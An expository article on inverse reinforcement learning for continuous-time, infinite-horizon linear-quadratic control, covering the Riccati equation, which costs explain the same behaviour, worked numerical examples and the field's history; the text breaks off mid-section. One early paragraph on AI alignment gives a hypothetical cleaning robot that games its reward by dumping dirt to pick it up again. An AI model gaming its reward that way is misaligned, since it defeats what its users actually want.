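# Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous time over infinite horizons

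## Inferring a cost from continuous behaviour with no end point

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's observed behaviour to infer the cost that the agent is minimising. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and papers use either word for the unknown. The observed agent is called the expert, and the system that infers the expert's cost is called the learner.

*Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous time and space* (Kamalapurkar, 2018) describes a fleet of unmanned aircraft in which human operators fly a few by remote control and the rest fly autonomously. The task can change in mid-flight, and only the operators know the current one. To help, an autonomous aircraft has to infer the objective from the behaviour of the human-piloted aircraft as they fly. Positions and control inputs vary continuously, and the flight has no scheduled end for the learner to take into account.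 Control theorists call this a problem in continuous time over an infinite horizon.

Inferring a cost is more useful than copying the operators' responses because a cost still applies where the expert has not yet acted. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) makes the same case for inferring objectives in a study of controllers that replan over a short moving window. It treats predicting decisions beyond the observed setting as a use in its own right.

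The subject also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, because people find it hard to write their objectives down correctly. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of dirt it picks up earns the most by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. People's behaviour is evidence about what their written objectives leave out, but using that evidence requires inferring a cost function from it.

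### The linear-quadratic problem

The state x is a vector of n numbers that describes the expert at one instant. For an aircraft it might hold positions and velocities, measured from where the aircraft should be. The input u is a vector of m numbers, such as thrust and control-surface settings. In a linear system, constant matrices A and B fix the rate at which the state changes:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

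A describes how the state would drift with no input at all, and B how the input pushes it. The expert chooses u so as to minimise the cost

J = ∫₀^∞ (x'Qx + u'Ru) dt

where the prime denotes a transpose. Q is symmetric and positive semidefinite, so x'Qx is never negative. R is symmetric and positive definite, so every non-zero input costs something. If Q = diag(2, 11), the state penalty is 2x₁² + 11x₂², and an error of one unit in x₂ costs as much as an error of about 2.3 units in x₁.

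The linear-quadratic regulator problem is to find the best u from A, B, Q and R. In the inverse problem, the learner has a record of x and u, usually knows or estimates A and B, and looks for Q and R.

The squared terms in the cost are a modelling choice. They penalise errors on either side of the target equally and large errors disproportionately, and many real objectives do neither. But they reduce the forward problem to a single matrix equation. Kamalapurkar notes that for nonlinear systems and costs, closed-form solutions are generally intractable and researchers use approximations instead.

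### Why time drops out

Suppose the expert is in state x at noon and again at one o'clock. The dynamics, the cost function and the infinite time remaining are the same on both occasions, so the minimum future cost and the best input are also the same, which means that they depend only on the state.

A deadline would break this symmetry, since an expert with an hour left and an expert with a minute left face different problems. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, set out the finite-horizon theory that the control theorist Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. There the matrix behind the optimal policy solves a differential equation backwards from the deadline, and the policy changes from moment to moment. For a learner the difference is considerable. Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, point out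 that over a finite horizon the number of feedback gains to identify grows with the horizon's length, whereas an infinite horizon leaves only one. (Finite horizons in continuous time have an inverse problem of their own, the subject of *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026).)

An infinite horizon can also make the total cost infinite. If an aircraft settled one metre off its target, it would incur a constant penalty indefinitely, and the cost integral J would diverge. If the cost penalises every persistent error, J can be finite only if the state converges to zero, and along an optimal trajectory the input also converges to zero.

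### From the cost to the policy

Let V(x) be the value function, the least cost that the expert still has to pay from state x. Over a short interval dt the expert pays (x'Qx + u'Ru) dt and arrives at the state x + (Ax + Bu) dt. If it chooses its input well now and continues to do so, the payment and the remaining cost add up to V(x):

V(x) = min over u of [ (x'Qx + u'Ru) dt + V(x + (Ax + Bu) dt) ]

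To first order, the last term equals V(x) + ∇V(x)'(Ax + Bu) dt, where ∇V is the gradient of V. Cancelling V(x) on both sides and dividing by dt leaves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

0 = min over u of [ x'Qx + u'Ru + ∇V(x)'(Ax + Bu) ]

Under optimal behaviour, the expert accumulates cost at the same rate as the remaining cost falls. The bracket is a convex quadratic in u, so setting its derivative, 2Ru + B'∇V(x), to zero gives the minimiser u = −½R⁻¹B'∇V(x).

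It remains to find V. In a linear system, doubling the starting state and the whole input signal doubles the whole trajectory, and a quadratic cost then goes up fourfold. This suggests V(x) = x'Sx for some symmetric matrix S. The gradient is then 2Sx, and the optimal policy is a linear feedback:

u = −Kx, with K = R⁻¹B'S

Putting this back into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation gives an expression of the form x'(…)x that has to vanish for every x. The matrix in the middle must therefore be zero:

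A'S + SA − SBR⁻¹B'S + Q = 0

This is the algebraic Riccati equation. It is Kalman's finite-horizon differential equation with the time derivative set to zero.

A short calculation confirms that the resulting policy really is the best one, and also gives the price of departing from it. If S solves the Riccati equation, then for any state and any input whatever,

x'Qx + u'Ru + 2x'S(Ax + Bu) = (u + Kx)'R(u + Kx)

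The third term on the left is the rate of change of x'Sx. Integrating over all time, for any input that brings the state to zero from a starting point x₀, gives

J = x₀'Sx₀ + ∫₀^∞ (u + Kx)'R(u + Kx) dt

The integral is never negative and is zero only if u = −Kx throughout, so every input that brings the state to rest has a cost of at least x₀'Sx₀.

### When the Riccati equation has the right solution

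The Riccati equation is quadratic in S and usually has several solutions. Two conditions single out the one that matters.

The pair (A, B) is stabilisable if some feedback makes every state decay to zero. Any part of the state that the input cannot influence must then decay by itself. If the pair is not stabilisable, some starting states lead to infinite cost whatever the expert does. Kalman's better-known controllability is stricter, because it requires that for every state, some input can drive it to zero in finite time. Bernhard and Deschamps give Kalman's test for controllability, which is that the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n.

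Detectability concerns the cost. The pair (A, Q) is detectable if every part of the state that does not decay on its own contributes to x'Qx. The one-dimensional system dx/dt = x + u with r = 1 and q = 0 shows why this is needed. Here the expert's cost penalises only control effort, so doing nothing is optimal, with zero total cost, even though the state grows without limit. The Riccati equation, 2s − s² = 0, has roots 0 and 2, and the optimum corresponds to the root 0, which gives zero gain and does not stabilise the system. If q is instead positive but arbitrarily small, letting the state grow without limit has infinite cost, and the optimal gain jumps from 0 to just above 2.

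If both conditions hold, exactly one positive semidefinite S solves the equation, and the feedback K = R⁻¹B'S brings every state to zero.

### Two worked examples

The scalar example is the same unstable system, dx/dt = x + u, with q = 3 and r = 1. Left alone, the state grows as eᵗ. The Riccati equation becomes

2s − s² + 3 = 0

with roots 3 and −1. A negative s would mean a negative cost, so s = 3 and k = 3. The expert applies u = −3x, the state obeys dx/dt = −2x, and x(t) = x₀e⁻²ᵗ. The running cost is 3x² + 9x² = 12x₀²e⁻⁴ᵗ, which integrates to 3x₀², in agreement with V(x₀) = sx₀².

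Any other stabilising gain gives a higher total cost. For u = −kx with k greater than 1, the cost is (3 + k²)x₀² / (2(k − 1)), which is 3.5x₀² for k = 2 and about 3.17x₀² for k = 4.

The example also quantifies the advantage of knowing the cost over copying the policy. Suppose the system changes to dx/dt = 2x + u, perhaps because the aircraft now carries a load. A learner that has copied k = 3 still stabilises it, at a cost of 6x₀². A learner that knows q = 3 and r = 1 can solve the Riccati equation again to find k = 2 + √7, about 4.65, which reduces the cost to about 4.65x₀². If the drift had risen to 4x, the state would have grown without bound under the copied gain.

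The expert's good performance makes learning harder. Under the optimal policy, less than 2 per cent of the initial error remains after two seconds. This decay keeps the infinite-horizon cost finite, but it also reduces the information available to the learner. Self, Abudia and colleagues warn in *Model-based inverse reinforcement learning for deterministic systems* that when an expert drives its state to a set point, the information in its trajectory can quickly decay to zero, and the learner's estimate may never converge.

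The two-state example comes from the simulations of Self, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

A = [2 1; 3 2], B = [2; 0.5], Q = diag(2, 11), R = 1.5

Without control, both modes of this system are unstable, growing at rates of about 3.73 and 0.27. The system is controllable by Kalman's test, since the matrix [B, AB] = [2 4.5; 0.5 7] (semicolons separate rows) has determinant 11.75. It is also detectable, because Q penalises every non-zero state.

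S is symmetric and so has three unknown entries, and the Riccati equation turns into three equations:

4s₁₁ + 6s₁₂ + 2 = (2s₁₁ + 0.5s₁₂)² / 1.5

s₁₁ + 4s₁₂ + 3s₂₂ = (2s₁₁ + 0.5s₁₂)(2s₁₂ + 0.5s₂₂) / 1.5

2s₁₂ + 4s₂₂ + 11 = (2s₁₂ + 0.5s₂₂)² / 1.5

Standard software solves these numerically. The positive definite solution, to two decimals, is

S = [2.54 2.25; 2.25 7.59]

and the feedback gain follows from K = R⁻¹B'S:

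K = [(2 × 2.54 + 0.5 × 2.25) / 1.5, (2 × 2.25 + 0.5 × 7.59) / 1.5] = [4.14 5.53]

With the rounded S, the two sides are 25.66 and 25.67 in the first equation, both 34.31 in the second, and 45.86 and 45.87 in the third. Repeating later calculations with these figures should produce discrepancies of about that size.

The value function is V(x) = 2.54x₁² + 4.50x₁x₂ + 7.59x₂². It has a cross term, although Q has none. The expert's total future penalty is therefore 14.63 from the state (1, 1) but only 5.63 from (1, −1), even though the immediate penalty 2x₁² + 11x₂² is 13 in both. The totals differ because of the dynamics. With no input, two errors of the same sign reinforce each other, and two of opposite sign partly cancel. Under the optimal feedback, the state spirals in to zero, shrinking roughly as e⁻³·⁵²ᵗ.

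### Two origins

Engineers took up the inverse problem partly because they had to choose Q and R before they could use Kalman's theory to derive a controller, and the choice was awkward. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, describe designers who tried one pair of matrices after another in the available software until the result looked good. They concluded that it might make more sense to start from a control law and look for the criterion it optimizes.

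Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria lead to a given optimal policy and found methods of solution for some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, analysed the problem completely for a constant linear system with a single input, a constant linear control law and a quadratic cost. He asked for all the costs that make a given law optimal. There may be none, because a stable law must also satisfy a condition on its frequency response. If one such cost exists, others do too.

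Obermayer and Muckler applied the idea to people. They took published linear models of human operators who were tracking a displayed error, assumed that the operators were optimising something, and ran Kalman's equations backwards. The operators tracked continuously and had no instructions about how a trial should end, so the two researchers dropped the terminal condition; the models had constant coefficients, so they could use the steady-state Riccati equation. For a system dx/dt = −ax + u with feedback gain k, and with r fixed at 1, they obtained

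q = k(k + 2a)

In the scalar example above, a = −1 and k = 3, so the formula gives q = 3 × 1 = 3, which is the correct value.

Obermayer and Muckler had trouble with larger models. In one set of eight third-order systems, every calculation produced a negative weight on one of the state variables, which would mean that the operator preferred error there. They suspected the models rather than the operators' tracking, since the models fed back fewer variables than the system contained. In one case they removed the problem by adding a moderate response to the missing variable. They also allowed that the operators might have been minimising something that was not quadratic. The sample was small and they called their data inconclusive, but the difficulty persists, because a nonsensical inferred cost can come from the expert, the model of the expert or the assumed form of the cost.

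Control theorists kept working on the problem under the name of inverse optimal control. Zhang and colleagues recount that by 1994 they could express the search for Q and R, given K, as a set of linear matrix inequalities, which computers handle well.

The question arose separately in machine learning. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed it as inverse reinforcement learning. One motive was that the rewards of people and animals cannot be observed directly; another was that a machine might learn a skill by first inferring its teacher's goal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the algorithms assume that the learner knows the entire policy,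 and the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. The main difficulty, which Kalman had also met, was that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

### How discrete decision processes differ

Ng and Russell worked with Markov decision processes. In the basic version, there are finitely many states and actions. The agent picks an action at each step, and the probability of each next state depends on the current state and the chosen action. The agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards. When the process has no end, a discount factor below one usually shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite. The linear-quadratic problem in this section has no discount, but its cost stays finite because the expert brings the state to rest.

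A single observation also gives the learner more information when the input varies continuously than when the expert chooses from a finite set of actions. If an expert with five actions picks the third, the learner finds out that none of the other four would have been better. This gives four inequalities, which many rewards satisfy strictly. Ng and Russell therefore used a linear programme to find a reward that separates the observed policy from its alternatives as widely as possible. A continuous input gives equations instead. The derivative with respect to the input is zero at the optimum, so 2Ru + 2B'Sx = 0, and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation also holds. Both are linear in the unknown entries of S, Q and R.

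A learner could sample the continuous system and treat it as discrete. Zhang and colleagues give the standard conversion for a sampling period Δt, in which A becomes e^(AΔt) and B becomes the integral of e^(Aτ)B over one period. The conversion is exact if the input stays constant between samples, but an expert that acts continuously changes its input during that time. In the scalar example with samples every tenth of a second, the discrete model with u = −3x predicts that the state falls to 0.790 of its value between samples, when it actually falls to 0.819. A learner that attributed this difference to the expert's objective would infer the wrong cost. The difference shrinks only with faster sampling.

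However, exact equations do not guarantee a unique answer. In the scalar example, the ratio of u to x is −3 at every instant, so recording beyond the first instant adds no information about the policy. The learner has to determine both q and r from one number, k = 3.

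## Which costs explain the same behaviour

The shortage of information in the scalar example also affects larger systems. An optimal expert applies u = −Kx, so its state obeys dx/dt = (A − BK)x and, from starting state x₀, equals e^((A − BK)t)x₀ at time t. Everything the learner could record is therefore determined by x₀, A, B and K. If two costs lead to the same K, they produce identical behaviour from every starting state at all times.

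This limits every method of inverse reinforcement learning for the linear-quadratic problem, including methods that never compute K. Longer records and better sensors can only make K more accurate. The argument assumes that the expert is exactly optimal and that the learner watches the expert on a single system.

K has mn entries, while the symmetric matrices Q and R have n(n + 1)/2 and m(m + 1)/2 independent entries. In the two-state example, the learner must therefore infer 4 unknowns from 2 numbers. For an aircraft with 12 states and 4 inputs, it must infer 88 unknowns from 48 numbers.

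### Gains that no cost explains

Before asking how many costs fit a gain, it is worth asking whether any does. For the scalar system dx/dt = ax + bu, Obermayer and Muckler's formula extends to any b and r as

q/r = k(k − 2a/b)

With a = b = 1, as in the scalar example, the gain k = 1.5 stabilises the system, since the state decays as e⁻⁰·⁵ᵗ, but the formula gives q/r = −0.75. The ratio is negative for every gain between 1 and 2. Any positive q makes the optimal gain exceed 2, so an expert with a gain of 1.5 corrects its errors too weakly to be minimising such a cost.

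A negative q can explain the expert's behaviour only if something outside the cost requires the expert to stabilise the system. With q = −0.75 and r = 1, the policy u = −1.5x has the lowest cost, 1.5x₀², among all inputs that bring the state to rest. Without that restriction, the expert would do nothing, and the cost would become ever more negative as the state grew.

For a single input and any number of states, Kalman's 1964 condition on the frequency response settles the question. Let g(ω) = (iωI − A)⁻¹B, which is the state's response to a unit sinusoidal input of frequency ω. Suppose an engineer cuts the feedback loop at the input and injects that sinusoid. The feedback returns −Kg(ω), and the difference between the injected and the returned signal, 1 + Kg(ω), is the return difference. Rearranging the Riccati equation gives

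|1 + Kg(ω)|² = 1 + g(ω)\*Qg(ω)/r

where the asterisk denotes the conjugate transpose. If Q is positive semidefinite, the right-hand side is never below 1. An optimal law therefore has a return difference of magnitude at least 1 at every frequency. Kalman also proved a converse, by which a stabilising law that meets the condition on a controllable system is optimal for some quadratic cost. In the scalar example, the squared magnitude is 1 + 3/(ω² + 1) for k = 3 and 1 − 0.75/(ω² + 1) for k = 1.5, so the second law fails at every frequency.

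Kalman's condition can exclude behaviour that looks reasonable. The double integrator, dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u, describes a unit mass at position x₁ with velocity x₂ under a force u. The law u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂ stabilises it for any positive k₁ and k₂, but Kalman's condition also requires k₂² ≥ 2k₁. When k₂² = 2k₁, a mass that starts from rest overshoots the target by about 4 per cent of its initial distance. An expert with a linear law that overshoots by more than this is not minimising any cost x'Qx + u'Ru with a positive semidefinite Q, even if it does its job well.

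Jameson and Kreindler took up systems with several inputs in 1973. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, restate their conditions. For a given K, a positive definite R and a positive semidefinite S satisfying K = R⁻¹B'S exist if and only if

- the m × m matrix KB has m linearly independent real eigenvectors;
- none of its eigenvalues is negative;
- KB has the same rank as K.

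(Cao and colleagues write the policy as u = Kx, which reverses the sign of the eigenvalues.) The conditions come from the formula K = R⁻¹B'S. Multiplying it by R on the left and B on the right gives RKB = B'SB, which is symmetric and positive semidefinite. A suitable change of input coordinates then makes KB symmetric too.

A vehicle in the plane whose input is its velocity, so that dx/dt = u, provides an example of failure. The gain K = [2 1; −1 2] brings it to the target along a spiral. Since B is the identity, KB equals K and has the complex eigenvalues 2 ± i, so no choice of Q and R makes this spiral optimal.

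These conditions guarantee R and S but not an acceptable Q. Cao and colleagues point out that the resulting Q need not be positive semidefinite. For example, the scalar gain k = 1.5 passes all three tests, since kb = 1.5, but requires q = −0.75.

If the cost can include a cross term between state and input, every stabilising gain K is optimal for some cost. One such cost is (u + Kx)'R(u + Kx), which is never negative and is zero whenever u = −Kx. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, add a cross term for discrete-time systems because their learner's dynamics may differ from the expert's, and the gain that reproduces the expert's closed-loop motion may then not be optimal for any standard cost. But with a cross term, a successful fit is no longer evidence of optimisation, since any stabilising behaviour would fit. Without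 one, a failed fit at least shows that the expert, the model or the form of the cost is wrong, as Obermayer and Muckler found with their negative weights.

### Scale and the zero cost

Multiplying Q and R by the same positive number multiplies S by that number and leaves K = R⁻¹B'S unchanged. The costs 3x² + u² and 6x² + 2u² therefore produce the same behaviour. This ambiguity does not affect predictions, because the two costs also have the same optimal policy on any other system. It matters only when comparing the inferred cost with another quantity, such as a price or a second expert's cost.

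Setting Q, R and S all to zero causes a worse problem. The optimality equations then hold at every state and input, because every action has zero cost. A learner that minimises the violation of those equations will find no violation there and stop. Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2022), in *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems by setting the first entry of R to a chosen positive number. Any true cost can be rescaled to match that number, since a positive definite R always has a positive first entry. An entry of Q would be riskier to fix, because its true value might be zero.

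Knowing part of the cost in advance can determine its true scale. Cao and colleagues prove that over a finite horizon, a learner that knows the state and terminal costs can recover R uniquely if and only if the rows of the time-varying gain K(t) are linearly independent over the horizon. Similarly, in the scalar example, a learner that knows q = 3 can substitute the observed gain into the Riccati equation to get s + s(1 − 3) + 3 = 0, which gives s = 3 and r = s/k = 1.

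### Costs with different weights

Many costs remain even after the scale is fixed. If Q and S give the observed K for a fixed R, then adding to S a symmetric matrix N with B'N = 0 changes neither the gain, R⁻¹B'(S + N), nor the quadratic term of the Riccati equation, K'RK. The equation still holds if Q changes by −(A'N + NA). If the new Q is positive semidefinite and detectable, it gives an equivalent cost, meaning a different (Q, R) whose optimal gain is the expert's.

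Since NB = 0, the rate of change of x'Nx along any trajectory is x'(A'N + NA)x. The change to the running cost is minus this rate, so it adds the same amount, x₀'Nx₀, to the total cost of every input that brings the state to rest. It therefore cannot affect the choice between those inputs. *Linear conic optimization for inverse optimal control* (2014) gives a general version for nonlinear systems, in which adding the rate of change of a function of the state to the running cost does not change the solutions of the optimal control problem. In the linear-quadratic problem, the condition B'N = 0 prevents a cross term.

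When B has full column rank, N can act only on the n − m directions that the inputs do not drive directly, so the possible matrices N form a space of dimension (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2. The scalar example has no such direction, so its ratio q/r is unique. The two-state example has one. The 12-state aircraft with 4 inputs has eight, which gives a 36-dimensional space for every admissible R.

In the two-state example, B = [2; 0.5], and N has to be a multiple of [1 −4; −4 16]. Taking N = 0.05[1 −4; −4 16] changes the cost from Q = [2 0; 0 11] to

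Q = [3 −1.65; −1.65 8.2]

and S to [2.59 2.05; 2.05 8.39]. The new gain is

K = [(2 × 2.59 + 0.5 × 2.05)/1.5, (2 × 2.05 + 0.5 × 8.39)/1.5] = [4.14 5.53]

exactly as before. The two costs do disagree about how much the expert pays. From the state (1, −1), the total rises from 5.63 to 6.88.

Kalman's identity shows the shortage of information from another angle. For this system and r = 1.5, g\*Qg is a fraction whose numerator has a constant term and a term in ω². Matching them to the observed return difference gives two equations:

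4q₁₁ + 2q₁₂ + 0.25q₂₂ = 10.75

12.25q₁₁ − 35q₁₂ + 25q₂₂ = 299.5

Both versions of Q satisfy them. With three unknowns, a line of solutions remains.

Only part of that line gives acceptable costs. For N = c[1 −4; −4 16], the matrix Q is [2 + 20c, −33c; −33c, 11 − 56c], which is positive semidefinite for c between about −0.078 and 0.127. At the lower end, Q penalises an error in x₂ about 35 times as heavily as an equal error in x₁, compared with 5.5 times in the true cost. At the upper end, Q penalises the error in x₁ more heavily. Even perfect data on this expert are therefore not enough to determine which state has the greater weight.

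With several inputs, R is uncertain too. It must make RKB symmetric. If the eigenvalues of KB are distinct and positive, this fixes R up to m positive multipliers, one for each eigenvector, and one combination of them is the overall scale. The total number of free parameters is then

m + (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2

which is 40 for the aircraft, precisely the gap between 88 and 48.

A finite horizon would remove much of this freedom. Zhang and colleagues prove that in discrete time, the sequence of closed-loop matrices determines Q uniquely if the horizon has at least n + 2 time points, R is the identity, there is no terminal cost, the system is controllable and A is invertible. At the final time the remaining cost is zero for every Q, so any two candidates have the same value function there. Working backwards from that time shows that the difference ΔQ between them must satisfy B'ΔQ = 0, then B'A'ΔQ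 = 0, and so on. Since the system is controllable, ΔQ must be zero. This argument needs a final time, so it does not apply to an expert with an infinite horizon.

The usual remedy is to restrict the form of Q. In the two-state example, the off-diagonal entry is −33c, so requiring a diagonal Q forces c = 0 and recovers the true cost. This restriction is an assumption about the expert that the data cannot confirm, and it is not always enough to identify the cost. For A = [1 1; 0 0], B = [1; 1] and a fixed r, all positive diagonal Qs with the same sum q₁₁ + q₂₂ give the same gain. A learner that relies on a diagonal Q should check that no non-zero N with B'N = 0 makes A'N + NA diagonal.

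### What happens when the dynamics change

Any equivalent cost is enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour on the same system, but equivalent costs can lead to different behaviour when the dynamics change.

Suppose the learner has inferred a cost from the two-state expert and applies it to the double integrator, with r = 1.5 as before. The Riccati equation for that system has a closed-form solution, k₁ = √(q₁₁/r) and k₂ = √(q₂₂/r + 2k₁). The table compares four equivalent costs. Its last column gives the extra cost, measured by the expert's true Q, that a learner incurs when it starts at rest one unit from the target.

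| c | Q | Gain on the original system | Gain on the double integrator | Extra true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.078 | [0.43 2.58; 2.58 15.38] | (4.14, 5.53) | (0.538, 3.366) | 39% |
| 0 (true) | [2 0; 0 11] | (4.14, 5.53) | (1.155, 3.105) | 0 |
| 0.05 | [3 −1.65; −1.65 8.2] | (4.14, 5.53) | (1.414, 2.880) | 4% |
| 0.127 | [4.54 −4.20; −4.20 3.88] | (4.14, 5.53) | (1.740, 2.463) | 23% |

For c = 0.05 the loss is small, but the motion is visibly different. The slower part of the response decays at a rate of 0.63 instead of 0.43, so the learner settles about a third sooner than the expert would. Near the ends of the range, the loss is serious. A test on the original system would not reveal these differences, because all four costs reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly there.

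New dynamics can also resolve the ambiguity. If the learner could watch the same expert control the double integrator, the gain (1.155, 3.105) would give q₁₁ = 1.5k₁² = 2 and q₂₂ = 1.5(k₂² − 2k₁) = 11. The off-diagonal entry doesn't affect the gain in that system, but the first of the two equations above then gives q₁₂ = 0. The learner therefore needs both systems to identify Q. This works only if the expert has the same cost in both settings, which may well not be true of a human operator who changes vehicles.

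### Experts with separate tasks

Some ambiguities come from the structure of the system. Imagine an expert that controls two unconnected copies of the scalar system, with gains of 3 and 4. The formula for q/r gives 3 for the first and 8 for the second, and the expert's behaviour is optimal for

3x₁² + u₁² + λ(8x₂² + u₂²)

with any positive λ. Since neither task interferes with the other, the expert never has to trade one off against the other, and its behaviour contains no information about their relative importance.

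Jean and Maslovskaya studied when different costs explain the same behaviour in *Inverse Optimal Control Problem* (2018), and extended the results to systems and costs that vary with time in *Inverse optimal control problem in the non autonomous linear-quadratic case* (2024). They prove that the inverse problem has more than one solution if and only if the problem has product structure, meaning that a change of state and input coordinates splits it into independent subproblems, each with its own states, inputs and cost. A problem with a single input cannot be split this way, so its solution is always unique. They also show that uniqueness is generic for constant systems, meaning it holds on an open and dense set of possible behaviours.

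For two reasons, this does not contradict the two-state example, which has a single input and a whole line of costs.

Jean and Maslovskaya count all the costs on the line as one solution. They allow cross terms and reduce every cost to the canonical form (u + Kx)'R(u + Kx), with the determinant of R normalised to 1. The costs on the line all have the same canonical form because they differ only by a quantity that depends on the endpoints of the trajectory.

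The second concerns the data. Their expert travels from a given starting point to a given final point in a given finite time, and the learner sees the optimal trajectories for all such choices. Each one has the form

x(t) = e^(A₊t)y₊ + e^(A₋t)y₋

where A₊ = A − BK₊ is stable, A₋ = A − BK₋ has only growing modes, and the vectors y₊ and y₋ depend on the end points. K₊ is the infinite-horizon gain K, and K₋ comes from the most negative solution of the Riccati equation. In the scalar example the roots 3 and −1 give the gains 3 and −1, and fixed-end trajectories combine e⁻²ᵗ with e²ᵗ. An expert that has to be somewhere in particular at the end therefore shows two gains. An infinite-horizon expert shows only K₊, and for a cost in canonical form it pays nothing at all, whatever R is.

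Only half of the theorem therefore carries over to infinite horizons. Product structure still implies that the relative weights are unidentifiable, but its absence no longer implies that they are identifiable. Take a coupled system with A = [0 1; 1 0] and B equal to the identity. The costs

Q = [9 −7; −7 16], R = diag(1, 1)

Q = [9 −11; −11 32], R = diag(1, 2)

both have the optimal gain K = diag(3, 4). The second problem has no product structure, so by Jean and Maslovskaya's theorem, experts with fixed end points would behave differently under the two costs. Over an infinite horizon, they behave identically.

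How often product structure arises in practice is open to dispute. Jean and Maslovskaya argue from genericity that with noisy data one can always assume the unique case. But engineered systems are not chosen at random, and Town and colleagues point out that the linearised dynamics of aerospace vehicles separate into longitudinal and lateral motion. They conclude that methods for real systems have to cope with multiple solutions, and their own method is an online observer that converges to an equivalent cost. Noise is also a problem when two subsystems are weakly coupled. Their relative weight may be unique in theory, but the evidence for it consists of small effects of one subsystem on the other, which measurement errors can easily swamp.

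A numerical test by Jean and Maslovskaya gives some idea of how accurately a cost can be recovered even when it is unique. On a system with three states and two inputs, they reconstructed K and R from three trajectories with fixed ends, using a grid of 20 time steps. They added noise at five amplitudes, from 0 to 0.2, and repeated the reconstruction 100 times for each. At the highest amplitude, 90 of the optimisations succeeded. The relative errors stayed below 0.4, so they conclude that the algorithm is stable. However, they averaged the estimates before calculating these errors, and a learner with a single noisy data set cannot do that.

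### From a recorded trajectory to a cost

If the learner can wait until it has collected its data, it can first estimate K and then look for costs that explain K.

For the first step, let X be the matrix whose columns are the recorded states and U the matrix whose columns are the inputs at the same instants. The least-squares estimate is

K̂ = −UX'(XX')⁻¹

The inverse exists if the recorded states span the state space. If the two-state expert applies u = −9.67 at the state (1, 1) and u = 1.39 at (1, −1), then k₁ + k₂ = 9.67 and k₁ − k₂ = −1.39, so K = [4.14 5.53]. Nguyen and Dao use the same regression for discrete-time data. It works equally well in continuous time because u = −Kx relates the state and the input at a single instant and involves no derivative.

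For the second step, the learner can use the linear matrix inequalities from 1994, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Boyd and colleagues. A linear matrix inequality requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive semidefinite. With K in place, the conditions for optimality become

(A − BK)'S + S(A − BK) + Q + K'RK = 0

B'S = RK

with Q and S positive semidefinite and R positive definite. Unlike in the Riccati equation, every unknown here appears linearly. The solutions form a convex set, and standard software can find one or prove that none exists. In the scalar example, the second equation gives s = kr and the first then gives q = k(k − 2)r. For k = 3 the solver can return q = 3 and r = 1, or any positive multiple, so the user has to fix the scale. For k = 1.5 it reports that the problem is infeasible.

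If the solutions form a family, the result depends on how the user chooses among them. Users often prefer a small Q, such as the one with the smallest trace. In the two-state example with r = 1.5, the trace is 13 − 36c, so it is smallest at the upper end of the range, c = 0.127. The resulting Q penalises x₁ more than x₂ and raises the learner's cost on the double integrator by 23 per cent. Minimising the off-diagonal entry instead recovers the true Q, but only because the true Q is diagonal.

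Errors in K̂ can be amplified in the recovered cost. In the scalar example, an estimate of 3.1 instead of 3 gives q = 3.41, so a 3 per cent error in the gain becomes an error of nearly 14 per cent in the cost. Estimation error can also leave K̂ with no exact cost even though the true gain has one. If an expert controls two identical scalar systems with k = 3, the true KB is 3 times the identity. An estimate of [3 0.01; −0.01 3] has the complex eigenvalues 3 ± 0.01i and violates Jameson and Kreindler's first condition, so the learner would wrongly conclude that the expert is not optimal.

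The remedy is to stop requiring an exact solution. The learner keeps the requirements on Q, R and S, fixes the scale, and minimises a weighted sum of the squared violations of the two equations. This problem is still convex and always yields a candidate solution. Zhang and colleagues mention that Priess and colleagues in 2015 identified K and then solved for Q and R on noisy discrete-time data with an infinite horizon. Nguyen and Dao also relax the equations in this way for discrete-time systems, and they replace A and B with quantities estimated by regression so that the learner does not need a model.

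Their version lets the user choose any positive definite R in advance. With a single input this only sets the scale, but with several inputs an arbitrary R can rule out an exact fit, because R has to satisfy a symmetry condition like the one on RKB above. Their final model-based algorithm searches over the value matrix alone, and the matrix inequality they print for it makes the recovered Q negative semidefinite when it should be positive, so that constraint needs to be corrected before the algorithm is implemented.

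Small violations of the equations do not guarantee a small error in behaviour. The learner should therefore solve the ordinary Riccati equation for the Q and R it has found and compare the resulting gain with K̂. It can also calculate the matrices N with B'N = 0 to find how much Q can vary without changing the gain. In the two-state example, this takes a few lines of arithmetic and would show the user that weights of 3 and 8.2 give the same gain as the inferred weights of 2 and 11.

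## Turning an observed trajectory into equations for the cost

A learner can turn each recorded state and input directly into equations for the cost, without first estimating K. This suits a learner that works while the expert is still acting, because each new measurement only adds equations to those the learner already has.

### Two equations from one instant

If the expert is optimal, the expression inside the minimum of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is zero at the observed input, and so is its derivative with respect to the input. The learner does not know S, Q or R, so it inserts guesses Ŝ, Q̂ and R̂ and calculates how far each condition is from holding:

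δ = 2x'Ŝ(Ax + Bu) + x'Q̂x + u'R̂u

Δ = 2B'Ŝx + 2R̂u

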